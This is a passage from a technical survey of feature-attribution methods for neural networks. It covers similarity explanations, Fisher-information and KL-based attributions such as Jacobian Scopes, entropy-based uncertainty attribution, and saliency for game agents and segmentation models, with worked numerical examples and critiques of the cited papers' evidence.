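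For ReLU networks without biases, the entries of $R$ sum to the similarity. For these networks, BiLRP with the simplest propagation rule reduces to gradient times input for each coordinate, as do integrated Jacobians with zero references. The methods differ because LRP can use other rules. BiLRP has a parameter that gives extra weight to positive connections, which is meant to reduce the noise in deep networks' gradients.

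Eberle and colleagues tested this on a task with a known answer. A network received two sequences of six digits and learned to count the positions where they matched, so the correct explanation links the matching digits. The simplest rule found the matches but also gave some pairs spurious negative scores. Setting the parameter to 0.09 removed most of these and brought the explanation closer to the correct one. The test assumes that a network that counts correctly does so by comparing the digits one by one. This assumption is plausible for such a simple task but harder to check on photographs.

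BiLRP showed that some similarities computed with hidden layers of the image classifier VGG-16 as encoders depended on the wrong features. Two video frames of a soccer player taking a corner kick were similar partly because of the motionless corner flag behind him. Old astronomical illustrations that differed by a rotation matched mainly at the centre and the border, which the rotation had left in place. A high similarity score for such a pair could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network recognises rotated objects.

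Eberle and colleagues also tested a prediction based on the explanations. On pairs of faces, the similarity at layer 31 depended on a few features such as the eyes or nose, while at layer 17 it depended on more of the face. They suspected that the later layer had lost information needed to identify people, so they trained simple classifiers on both layers. On a set of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with layer 17 and 19% with layer 31. This is better evidence than a plausible heat map, but it rests on few explained pairs, and layer 17 might have been more accurate for other reasons.

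A pair matrix is difficult to display because two colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels have about 23 billion pairs of input values. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), which applies BiLRP to scanned pages, pools the scores over regions of 15 by 15 pixels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) draws the scores as lines between patches of the two images and leaves out those close to zero. Many small scores can add up, so the visible lines may not account for most of the similarity.

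### Masking both inputs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate pair contributions without derivatives. They mask random patches of the image and random words of the caption, and record the cosine similarity $\nu(M)$ when only the set $M$ of patches and words remains. They then fit

$$\hat\nu(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

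by least squares. The coefficients $e_{ij}$ cover pairs of a word and a patch, but also pairs of words and pairs of patches. The matrix from the integrated Jacobians has no entries for pairs within one input.

Each patch or word stays in the input with probability $p$. When $p = 0.5$, every subset has equal weight, and the coefficients are *Banzhaf interactions*, which are related to the Shapley value from game theory. A larger $p$ gives more weight to inputs with few parts missing, which look more like ordinary pictures and captions.

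If we use the inner product instead of the cosine, the running example fits this form exactly. The two values of $a$ add 18 to the similarity if both are present, and the two values of $b$ add −2, so for any $p$ the fit returns 18 and −2 for these pairs and zero for all other coefficients. To get one score per feature, Baniecki and colleagues add $p$ times the feature's pair coefficients to its own coefficient. For $p = 0.5$, the scores of the four features are $(9, -1)$ and $(9, -1)$, which sum to 16. For $p = 0.7$, they are $(12.6, -1.4)$ twice, which sum to 22.4. So these scores don't satisfy completeness in general, and their scale depends on how much the user masks.

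The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for large inputs Baniecki and colleagues keep only the most important features, for example 72, which form 2,556 pairs. Because the image and caption have separate encoders, they can also encode a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions in 2,000 runs, then compute a million similarities, one for each combination. These similarities aren't independent, so they carry less information than a million separate samples would, but reusing the encodings made the whole calculation about five times faster.

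#### Comparison with integrated Jacobians

Baniecki and colleagues compared their method with that of Moeller and colleagues on pictures assembled from four ImageNet photographs, with captions that named one to four of the objects. A word should have positive interactions with the patches of its own object and negative ones elsewhere. The score is the share of the total absolute interaction that has the expected sign, and random values score 0.25:

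| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one score per feature) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (one score per feature) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weighted Banzhaf interactions, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that give each feature a single score got worse as the caption named more objects, because they can't assign a patch to a particular word. Integrated Jacobians did best with two or more objects. But the measure assumes that CLIP penalises mismatches, so a correct explanation could score poorly if the model ignored the other objects.

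The Banzhaf interactions did better than the integrated Jacobians when Baniecki and colleagues deleted or inserted patches and words and measured the similarity. They attribute the difference to the integrated Jacobians' lack of terms for single features and for pairs within one input. That is probably right, but the test also favours their own method, because they fitted it to the similarities of masked inputs. The effect of $p$ is consistent with this advantage. Fitting with $p = 0.7$ gave better results when less than half of the input was missing, and fitting with $p = 0.3$ did when more than half was.

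In one of their examples, the pair scores showed that the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". A heat map of the image would have highlighted the same patch without showing which word it matched, so a viewer could easily have missed the mistake.

Pairs of features may still not be enough. To match "a red car and a blue bus" to the right photograph, a model has to connect three features: "red", "car" and the patch that shows the car. The fit with pair coefficients can only approximate this three-way interaction, and Baniecki and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. The integrated Jacobians divide the contribution among word-patch pairs, so a user would see "red" and "car" each linked to the patch, but not whether the model had combined them.

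## Explaining a whole output distribution

A classifier or a language model returns a probability distribution, so instead of choosing a class, a foil or a corpus, the user can ask which features move the whole distribution. This suits outputs that have no single right answer, such as the next word of a sentence that a translator could phrase in several ways. It requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

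$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise.

### Removing a feature

The simplest score is occlusion with a different yardstick. Set feature $i$ to the baseline, run the model again, and compute the divergence between the old and new outputs:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x\text{ without }i)\big).$$

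In the two-feature classifier, removing $a$ changes the probabilities from $(0.867, 0.117, 0.016)$ to $(0.665, 0.090, 0.245)$, a divergence of about 0.217. Removing $b$ changes them to $(0.488, 0.488, 0.024)$, a divergence of about 0.324. So $b$ matters more, although $a$ has three times the weight of $b$ in the logit of class 1.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence can change the ranking. With the altered output first, the scores are 0.470 for $a$ and 0.425 for $b$. The original order weights each class by its probability at the explicand, so class 3's rise from 1.6% to 24.5% when $a$ is removed has little effect, whereas the reverse order weights that rise by 24.5%. The original order seems the better default for explaining the prediction the model made, but a paper that reports "KL importance" should state which order it uses.

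These scores have no sign, so they don't show which classes a feature helped. They also aren't complete, because they sum to 0.541 while the divergence between the explicand's output and the baseline's is 0.658. Applying a complete method to the target $\gamma(u) = -\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(u))$ fixes the second problem. Integrated gradients gives $(0.310, 0.347)$ and the Shapley value gives $(0.275, 0.382)$, and both pairs sum to 0.658 before rounding.

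Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, introduced a Shapley method of this kind, SHAP-KL, because explanations of a chosen class can make that class look more likely than it is. They call this *label leakage*. In the running example, the full prediction gives class 2 a probability of 0.117. Feature $a$ supports class 2 and $b$ opposes it, so an explanation of class 2 highlights $a$. With only $a$ present, the model gives class 2 a probability of 0.488, about four times as high. A score based on the whole distribution would penalise $a$ for this, because the output with $a$ alone is further from the full prediction than the output with $b$ alone.

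### From the divergence to the Fisher information matrix

A gradient of the divergence at the explicand is zero for every feature, since the comparison of an output with itself is at its minimum there. The first informative term is the quadratic one. To find it, write $\delta$ for a small change in the input and expand each log-probability to second order:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx -\sum_k p_k\Big(\delta^\top\nabla\log p_k + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2\log p_k\,\delta\Big).$$

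1. The first term vanishes, because $p_k\nabla\log p_k = \nabla p_k$ and the probabilities always sum to one.
2. For the second term, differentiating $\log p_k$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2\log p_k = \frac{\nabla^2 p_k}{p_k} - \nabla\log p_k\,\nabla\log p_k^\top.$$

3. After multiplication by $p_k$ and summation, the terms $\nabla^2 p_k$ also cancel. What remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_k p_k\,\nabla\log p_k\,\nabla\log p_k^\top.$$

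$F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, here with one row and column per input feature. In terms of the logits it equals

$$F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

The middle factor is the Fisher matrix for the logits, and multiplying by the Jacobian $J$ on both sides "pulls it back" to the input. Computing this second-order quantity requires only first derivatives of the network.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) states as a theorem that $F$ is the covariance of the logit gradients when the class is drawn from the model's own probabilities. The diagonal entry for a feature is therefore the variance of its effects on the logits. Feature $b$ has effects of 1, −1 and 0, whose variance is about 0.422. Feature $a$ has larger effects of 3, 3 and 0, but their variance is only about 0.141 because the first two classes have the same effect and hold 98% of the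 probability. Adding the same function to every logit adds the same amount to each of a feature's effects. This doesn't change their variance, so the shift problem doesn't affect the diagonal.

The approximation holds for small changes. For complete removal, half the diagonal gives divergences of 0.070 and 0.211, well below the true values of 0.217 and 0.324. The ranking is still correct here, but it may not be on a real network.

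Computing the diagonal exactly takes one backward pass per output. The definition of $F$ also gives a way to estimate it with less computation, which is to draw a class from the model's probabilities, backpropagate its log-probability, square the result, and average over several draws. The estimate is right on average but can be noisy. In the running example, nearly all of the score for $a$ comes from class 3, which has a 1 in 63 chance of being picked on each draw.

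### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, reduce the calculation to one backward pass for language models. Let $y$ be the model's final internal vector, or hidden state, at the position where it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The logits are $z = Wy$, where $W$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. Each input token $t$ enters the model as a vector $x_t$, and $J_t$ is the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to $x_t$. The score of token $t$ is

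$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|_2.$$

This is the most that a small change to $x_t$, of fixed length, can move $y$ in the direction $v$. Backpropagating the scalar $v^\top y$ once, with $v$ held fixed, gives the scores of all tokens. Liu and colleagues offer three choices of $v$:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of $W$ for a chosen token. This is ordinary saliency on that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses $u_1$, the direction in which a small change of $y$ moves the output distribution furthest. It is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher matrix for $y$, $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$.
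- **Temperature Scope** uses $\hat y = y/\|y\|$, the direction of the hidden state itself. Its target is the length of $y$, which acts like an inverse temperature. If the direction stays fixed, a longer $y$ stretches all the logits and sharpens the distribution.

We can try all three on the running example by treating the logits as the hidden state, with $W$ the identity matrix and $a$ and $b$ as the two tokens:

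| Score | Direction v | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope, class 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Fisher Scope | (0.728, −0.684, −0.045) | 0.13 | 1.41 |
| Temperature Scope | (0.894, 0.447, 0) | 4.02 | 0.45 |
| Square root of the Fisher diagonal | none | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope are both supposed to describe the whole distribution, but $b$ is ten times as important as $a$ under one, while $a$ is nine times as important as $b$ under the other.

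#### What the single direction leaves out

The complete Fisher score of a token is the sum of the diagonal entries for its coordinates. It is proportional to the average divergence that small random changes to the token would cause. Liu and colleagues write it as a sum over all the eigenvectors $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F_t) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|u_i^\top J_t\|_2^2.$$

Fisher Scope keeps only the first term. On 1,000 passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the first eigenvalue made up about 37% of the total on average, and the first ten about 65%. The share approached 100% only beyond about a thousand eigenvalues.

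Even when the first eigenvalue has a high share of the total, the first term can miss most of an individual feature's attribution. In the running example, that share is 90%, but the first term keeps only 0.004 of the 0.141 for $a$, because the leading direction is almost exactly class 1 against class 2 and $a$ moves both together. Fisher Scope thus comes close to automatically selecting the contrast between the two most likely outputs, and it drops most of what lies outside that contrast.

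Liu and colleagues defend the truncation on practical grounds. Raising the number of directions from 1 to 256 improved their ablation score only slightly but required 256 times as many backward passes. Finding $u_1$ takes an eigenvector calculation but no further pass through the network.

#### Temperature Scope as label-free saliency

Temperature Scope turns out to be the saliency version of label-free importance, applied to the final hidden state. The label-free target is $\langle y(x), y(u)\rangle$, and its gradient for token $t$ at the explicand is $J_t^\top y$. So

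$$\text{influence}_t^{\text{Temp}} = \|\hat y^\top J_t\|_2 = \frac{\|J_t^\top y\|_2}{\|y\|_2}.$$

The denominator is the same for all tokens, so the two methods rank them identically. In the running example, dividing $(18, 2)$ by the length 4.47 gives $(4.02, 0.45)$.

Temperature Scope has the same weakness as that method: the score depends on how the network scales its embedding. If the classifier's hidden state were $(a, b)$, with the coefficients 3, 1 and −1 moved into $W$, every output would stay the same, but Temperature Scope would give $(0.71, 0.71)$. This matters for the language models in the tests, whose last step before $W$ rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Moving those constants into $W$ wouldn't change any prediction, but $y$ would then have the same length for every input, and every Temperature score would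 be zero. This makes the method's good results rather puzzling, and Liu and colleagues don't discuss it.

Temperature Scope's scores can be read as explanations of uncertainty if the normalised logits $W\hat y$ stay fixed. In that case, lengthening $y$ always lowers the entropy of the output, so tokens rank the same by their effect on length as by their effect on entropy. But changing an input token normally changes the direction of $y$ as well. In the running example, the actual gradient of the entropy is $(-0.176, -0.458)$, which puts $b$ first, while Temperature Scope puts $a$ first by a wide margin.

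The argument is more convincing for numerical forecasts, where the predicted distribution over number tokens is close to a bell curve and the length of $y$ controls its width. When LLaMA was given a chaotic time series, Temperature scores were high at earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. Fisher Scope gave weaker scores to early numbers, perhaps because it also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens that aren't numbers.

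#### Tests on two datasets

Liu and colleagues tested six models on two tasks, with 1,000 passages each. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a story passage that people can only guess after reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 supplies German sentences with English translations, and the model predicts the final word of the translation. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the change in the log-probability of the correct word. More negative is better. The baselines were integrated gradients and input times gradient, both on the correct word's logit:

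| Model | LAMBADA, best baseline | LAMBADA, best Scope | IWSLT2017, best baseline | IWSLT2017, best Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 | −1.86 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.55 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 | −1.67 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

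Removing random tokens scored between −0.18 and −0.42. In paired tests over the passages, a Scope won significantly in 10 of the 12 settings. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B on IWSLT2017 was inconclusive ($p = 0.12$), and integrated gradients won clearly for Gemma-3 4B on IWSLT2017.

Most of the margins are small. The significant wins range from 0.029 to 0.162, so the correct word kept roughly 3% to 15% less of its probability than with the best baseline. Liu and colleagues also picked the best Scope and the best baseline for each setting using the same passages they then tested, which makes the p-values somewhat too low. But if Fisher Scope had been chosen in advance, it would still have beaten the better baseline's average in 11 of the 12 settings, and Temperature Scope would have in nine.

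They find it surprising that methods with no access to the correct word did better than methods aimed at it, and suggest that tracking the whole distribution finds the relevant tokens more reliably. But there may be a simpler explanation. The targeted methods all explain the word's *logit*, while the test measures its *log-probability*, which also depends on the logits of competing words. Fisher Scope takes those words into account and logit saliency doesn't. The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, the gradient of the correct word's log-probability. Without it, we can't tell whether the gain comes from explaining the whole distribution or just from including the softmax.

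The paper suggests that the Gemma exception comes from the model's attention design, which alternates between local and global layers, but its robustness check points to the use of zero vectors to replace tokens. With a padding token instead, a Scope was best or tied in all 12 settings. On Gemma-3 4B with IWSLT2017, Temperature Scope went from the worst of the five methods (−0.99) to the best (−0.48, against −0.43 for the best baseline method). The zero-vector test may have favored integrated gradients, which uses an all-zero input as its reference.

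### Earlier methods without a chosen output

Liu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier method exploits the full distribution, and that their methods are the first to attribute it natively. This claim is too broad, because several groups had already scored features by their effect on all the outputs at once.

#### Game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that return a *policy*, a probability for each possible move in an Atari game. They asked how much the policy changes when one region of the screen loses its information. For each region they blurred the picture locally, ran the agent again, and computed

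$$S = \tfrac12\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits for all the moves and $x'$ is the blurred frame. Nobody has to choose a move. In Pong, the maps showed that an agent preparing its winning shot paid little attention to anything but its own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent, which watching it play hadn't revealed.

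They used logits because the maps looked sharper than with probabilities. In the running example, the score with logits is 9 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, the opposite order to the KL divergence, while with probabilities it is 0.047 for $a$ and 0.140 for $b$. Adding the same function to every logit also changes the logit score.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that such scores aren't specific to the move the agent made. In one chess position, the program Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop. The white queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so a score based on the overall change highlights it. The score also highlights a black pawn, because removing the pawn makes a different bishop move attractive.

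Their alternative, SARFA, combines two quantities for a chosen move. $\Delta p$ is the drop in that move's softmax probability when a piece disappears. $K = 1/(1+D)$ is near 1 if the relative probabilities of the *other* moves hardly change, where $D$ is the KL divergence between those probabilities after and before the removal. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

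So here a larger divergence lowers a feature's score. In the running example, with class 1 as the chosen move, $a$ scores 0.287 and $b$ scores 0.545. Removing $a$ reverses the order of classes 2 and 3, which lowers its score.

Puri and colleagues showed fifteen puzzles to forty chess players. The players solved 56.7% without a map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps, and 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. They solved 24.6% with maps from a third method, which scores only the change in the chosen move's expected reward. (The paper's text calls these last maps marginally better than none, which is inconsistent with the figures.) A map that marks the pieces involved in the best move gives the player a hint, so the experiment measures how useful the maps are to players and is weaker evidence of how well they describe the program.

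The objection is fair when the question is why the agent chose that move, but it doesn't apply to what Greydanus and colleagues asked, which was what the agent's behaviour as a whole depends on. The same problem arises with agents that estimate a value for each move. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that these estimates combine the value of the current situation with the merit of each move, so a change in all of them may have nothing to do with the decision.

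#### Time series

FIT, by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, does use the KL divergence. It explains models that update a prediction as measurements arrive, such as a patient's risk on a hospital ward. Suppose the model has seen everything up to time $t-1$, and a set of new measurements $x_t$ comes in. The importance of a subset $S$ of them is

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1,S}\big),$$

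where $p_t$ is the new prediction, $p_{t-1}$ the old one, and $p_{t-1,S}$ the prediction from the past plus the measurements in $S$ alone. The first term is how far the prediction moved, and the second is how much of the movement $S$ leaves unexplained. A negative score means that $S$ alone would have led the prediction further astray than no new data at all. To compute $p_{t-1,S}$, a generative model fills in plausible values for the missing measurements, and FIT averages the predictions.

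If we treat the zero baseline as the past and the explicand as the new data, and leave missing features at zero, FIT gives 0.333 for $a$, 0.441 for $b$ and 0.658 for both together.

Tonekaboni and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which measurement mattered and when. The scores below are the area under the ROC curve for finding those measurements, where 0.5 is chance:

| Data | FIT | Best other method |
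|---|---|---|
| A spike in one series changes the label | 0.968 | 0.943 |
| A hidden state decides which series matters | 0.798 | 0.565 |
| The same, with smoother series | 0.720 | 0.590 |

FIT's lead is large where the relevant series changes over time. But in the spike data, an occlusion method that draws replacements from the data scored 0.932 to FIT's 0.866 on a measure better suited to rare events. The labels in the first two simulations have only two values, so a single number determines the output distribution. FIT's advantage there must come from comparing each prediction with the previous one and from using realistic replacements, and the results can't show whether a divergence over many outputs helps.

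#### What is left of the priority claim

There are also precedents that use gradients rather than removing features as these methods do, which matters because Liu and colleagues limit part of their claim to gradients. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, compare a translation model's next-word distributions with and without the preceding sentences, and trace the difference to individual words of the context. One of their targets is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and they score words by the length of its gradient. The gradient isn't zero, because the second distribution comes from a different input. For classifiers, *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) applied integrated gradients to the entropy of the output, which also depends on every class.

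The Fisher matrix at the input has also been used before. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) used it to find small changes that fool a classifier, and used its eigenvalues to detect them. *Geometry matters* (2020) applied it to text. Swapping one word for a synonym could flip the predicted sentiment of reviews with a large leading eigenvalue, while swapping in several antonyms at once had no effect on reviews with a small one. Those papers mostly study how fragile an input is. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) does score individual input nodes, but it uses Fisher information about the network's weights.

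*Jacobian Scopes* seems to make a narrower new contribution. It scores each token of a language model's input using one backward pass along the leading Fisher direction.

### Explaining uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Attributing the entropy of the output distribution doesn't require choosing a class. Unlike the divergence, entropy isn't at a minimum at the explicand, so plain gradients work. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* uses entropy to find the parts of a picture that make a classifier of cats and dogs uncertain. Pixels with positive scores raise the entropy, and those with negative scores lower it.

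Entropy does not depend on which class is most probable. In the running example, changing $b$ from 1 to −1 swaps the probabilities of classes 1 and 2. The prediction reverses and the KL divergence is 1.50, but the entropy stays at 0.441.

The two targets can also rank features differently when the totals agree. The baseline's prediction is uniform, so the entropy falls by 0.658 between baseline and explicand, exactly the divergence between them. These are the Shapley values:

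| Target | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the KL divergence from the full prediction | 0.275 | 0.382 | 0.658 |
| Entropy | −0.350 | −0.308 | −0.658 |

Feature $a$ alone gives a prediction with almost no probability on class 3 and an even split between the other two classes. This prediction is fairly certain but matches the real one poorly. Feature $b$ alone gives a less certain prediction that is closer to the real one. The second row shows what made the model confident, and the first shows what produced this particular prediction.

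Watson, O'Hara and colleagues developed the entropy version in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023). The payoff is the average entropy over possible values of the missing features. They suggest using this version to detect when new data differ from the training data and to decide which feature to measure next.

#### Several uncertain outputs

Their payoff measures one output at a time, so it can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a weather model predicts the temperatures at noon and at 1 p.m., each with a variance of 1, and a feature raises the correlation between the two from 0 to 0.9. Neither forecast becomes more or less certain on its own, so separate explanations give the feature a score of zero. But the two temperatures become more predictable together, and their joint entropy falls by 0.83 nats.

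Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, call this a structural blind spot and trace it to the theorem by Biccari and colleagues, under which any rule that keeps the Shapley axioms must treat each output separately. Their way round it is to keep the rule and change the payoff. They define three:

- **Marginal:** the entropy of each output on its own, as in Watson and colleagues.
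- **Sequential:** the entropy of each output given all the earlier ones.
- **Joint:** the entropy of all the outputs together.

The joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, and the Shapley value is linear, so each feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores. In the weather example, the feature's sequential scores are 0 for noon and −0.83 for 1 p.m. given noon. If the outputs are independent given the input, the marginal and sequential scores are equal.

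Sequential scores depend on the order in which the outputs are scored. If 1 p.m. came first, noon would receive the whole −0.83. A forecast's outputs can be ordered by time, but blood values have no natural order, so for them only the joint score avoids an arbitrary choice.

#### Uncertainty from outside the distribution

Some recent methods measure uncertainty differently and therefore explain something else. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) measures it as disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. It attributes each member's prediction to the features, then takes the variance of each feature's scores across the members. This variance can be positive even when the members' predictions agree. If one member gives two features scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3, both predict a total of 4 above the baseline, yet each feature gets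 a variance of 1. The variance of the total also includes the covariances between features, which cancel the variances here, but a method that keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix omits them.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty as a sum of reconstruction errors, one per feature, so the errors themselves serve as the explanation. A second version multiplies each error by the feature's importance to the prediction. The errors show a doctor which measurements look unusual. But a patient with ordinary measurements can still fall between two diagnoses, and the entropy of the prediction would show that doubt while the reconstruction error wouldn't.

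## Explaining segmentations, detected objects and predicted curves

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of an image. It returns one logit per class at each pixel, or about a million outputs for a 224 by 224 image and 20 classes. That is too many for a separate heat map each, but neighbouring outputs belong together, so a user can ask about one part of the image, such as a car. The outputs of object detectors and of models that predict a curve over time are also arranged in space or time, unlike a plain list of classes.

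### Sums over a region

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, extend Grad-CAM to segmentation by summing one class's logits over a chosen set of pixels $R$:

$$\gamma(u) = \sum_{(i,j)\in R} z^c_{ij}(u).$$

Vinogradova and colleagues call the method Seg-Grad-CAM. If $R$ is a single pixel, the map explains why the model assigns the class to that pixel. If $R$ contains the pixels of one car, the map explains the prediction for that car, and if $R$ is the whole image, it shows which areas the model uses as evidence for cars in general. They trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on the Cityscapes collection of street photographs. When they summed the "sky" logits over a whole photograph, the map was strongest on a tree. They suggest that trees help the model to recognise sky, which is plausible,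 but they show only pictures and don't test the idea quantitatively.

The two-feature classifier shows how much the attribution depends on the region $R$. Suppose that $z_1 = 3a+b$ and $z_2 = 3a-b$ are the logits of one class at two neighbouring pixels. The attribution is $(3, 1)$ for the first pixel, $(3, -1)$ for the second and $(6, 0)$ for their sum. Increasing $b$ raises $z_1$ and lowers $z_2$ by the same amount, so its effects cancel in the sum and $b$ disappears from the regional map. A map for a whole object can therefore miss the features that determine its exact outline.

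Seg-Grad-CAM can also highlight places that have no influence on the chosen pixels. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight and displays the whole map, including cells too far away to affect $R$. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes a version that multiplies derivatives and activations cell by cell, so cells without influence get a value of zero. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with driving scenes, also requires the heat map to sum to the target. Seg-Grad-CAM generally doesn't meet this requirement, because it averages the weights and clips negative values.

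The choice of layer also affects the map. Vinogradova and colleagues found that maps from the middle of the U-Net were the most informative, and that maps from layers closer to the output looked increasingly like the predicted segmentation. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) takes its maps from the last decoder layer, so they may show little more than the region the model segmented as polyp.

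### Holding the predicted mask fixed

The polyp paper sums the logits over the pixels that the model labelled as polyp. This is a natural choice of $R$, but the predicted mask depends on the input. This dependence doesn't affect a gradient at the explicand, because the mask comes from a threshold and stays the same under an infinitesimal change of the input. For occlusion, SHAP or integrated gradients, one has to decide whether to recompute the mask for every altered image.

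In the two-pixel example, suppose the model labels a pixel as polyp when its logit is positive. Both pixels are in the mask at the explicand, and their logits sum to 6. Removing $a$ changes the logits to 1 and −1. With the original mask, the sum drops by 6, to 0. With a recomputed mask, the second pixel is excluded and the sum drops by only 5, to 1. Recomputing the mask is equivalent to summing $\max(z, 0)$ over the image, where $z$ is a pixel's logit, so once a logit is negative, lowering it further doesn't change the sum.

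Holding the mask fixed, like holding the predicted class fixed, means we measure support for the same class in the same region of every altered image. But this can miss changes outside the mask: if altering a feature makes the predicted mask spread to neighbouring pixels, the sum over the original mask may not change at all. To explain why the object ends where it does, we could subtract the logits in a ring around the mask from those inside it.

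Summing over every point avoids having to choose among them, but it includes the background. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), which segments brain tumours in three-dimensional scans, sums a class's logits over blocks of 128 by 128 by 128 points. Each sum covers about 2.1 million logits, and in most blocks the tumour will account for few of them. The paper also rescales each block's map to run from 0 to 1 before joining the blocks into one heat map, so a block with hardly any evidence for a tumour can look as bright as one that contains a tumour.

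### Separating an object from its context

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, look for the smallest part of an image that preserves the prediction inside $R$. They search for a map $m$ with values between 0 and 1, where 0 replaces a pixel with a constant colour, and minimise

$$\lambda\|m\|_1 + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\max\big(f^c_{ij}(x) - f^c_{ij}(x_m),\ 0\big).$$

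Here $x_m$ is the altered image and $f^c_{ij}$ is the model's prediction for class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. The first term penalizes every visible pixel, and the second penalizes every pixel in $R$ where the prediction has weakened. Clipping at zero before summing prevents the cancellation seen above. In the two-pixel example, removing $b$ changes the logits from 4 and 2 to 3 and 3. The sum stays at 6, but the average shortfall is 0.5, because the second pixel's gain does not offset the first pixel's loss.

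To explain the role of context, Hoyer and colleagues keep the object visible and let $m$ restore only its surroundings. The resulting map shows which surroundings the model needs, besides the object, to be as confident as it was with the full image. The map is empty if the object alone is enough. It can also omit context that the model uses, because if either a road or a bicycle would be enough, the smallest map includes only one.

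They tested this on handwritten digits over textured backgrounds, with a different texture in the upper and lower half of each image. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half. The networks learned the association, and their accuracy on that digit fell when the textures were random. A good context map for the digit should highlight the half with the associated texture. More than 90% of the score from Grid Saliency fell in that half. For saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the share was about 50%, no better than chance. Integrated gradients detected that context mattered for the biased digit, but it also gave high context scores to unbiased digits. The comparison is slightly unfair to the gradient methods, since Hoyer and colleagues discarded the signs of their scores.

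On 500 Cityscapes photographs, they added up the context scores by the type of object they fell on:

| True class | Predicted class | Score on bicycles | Score on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

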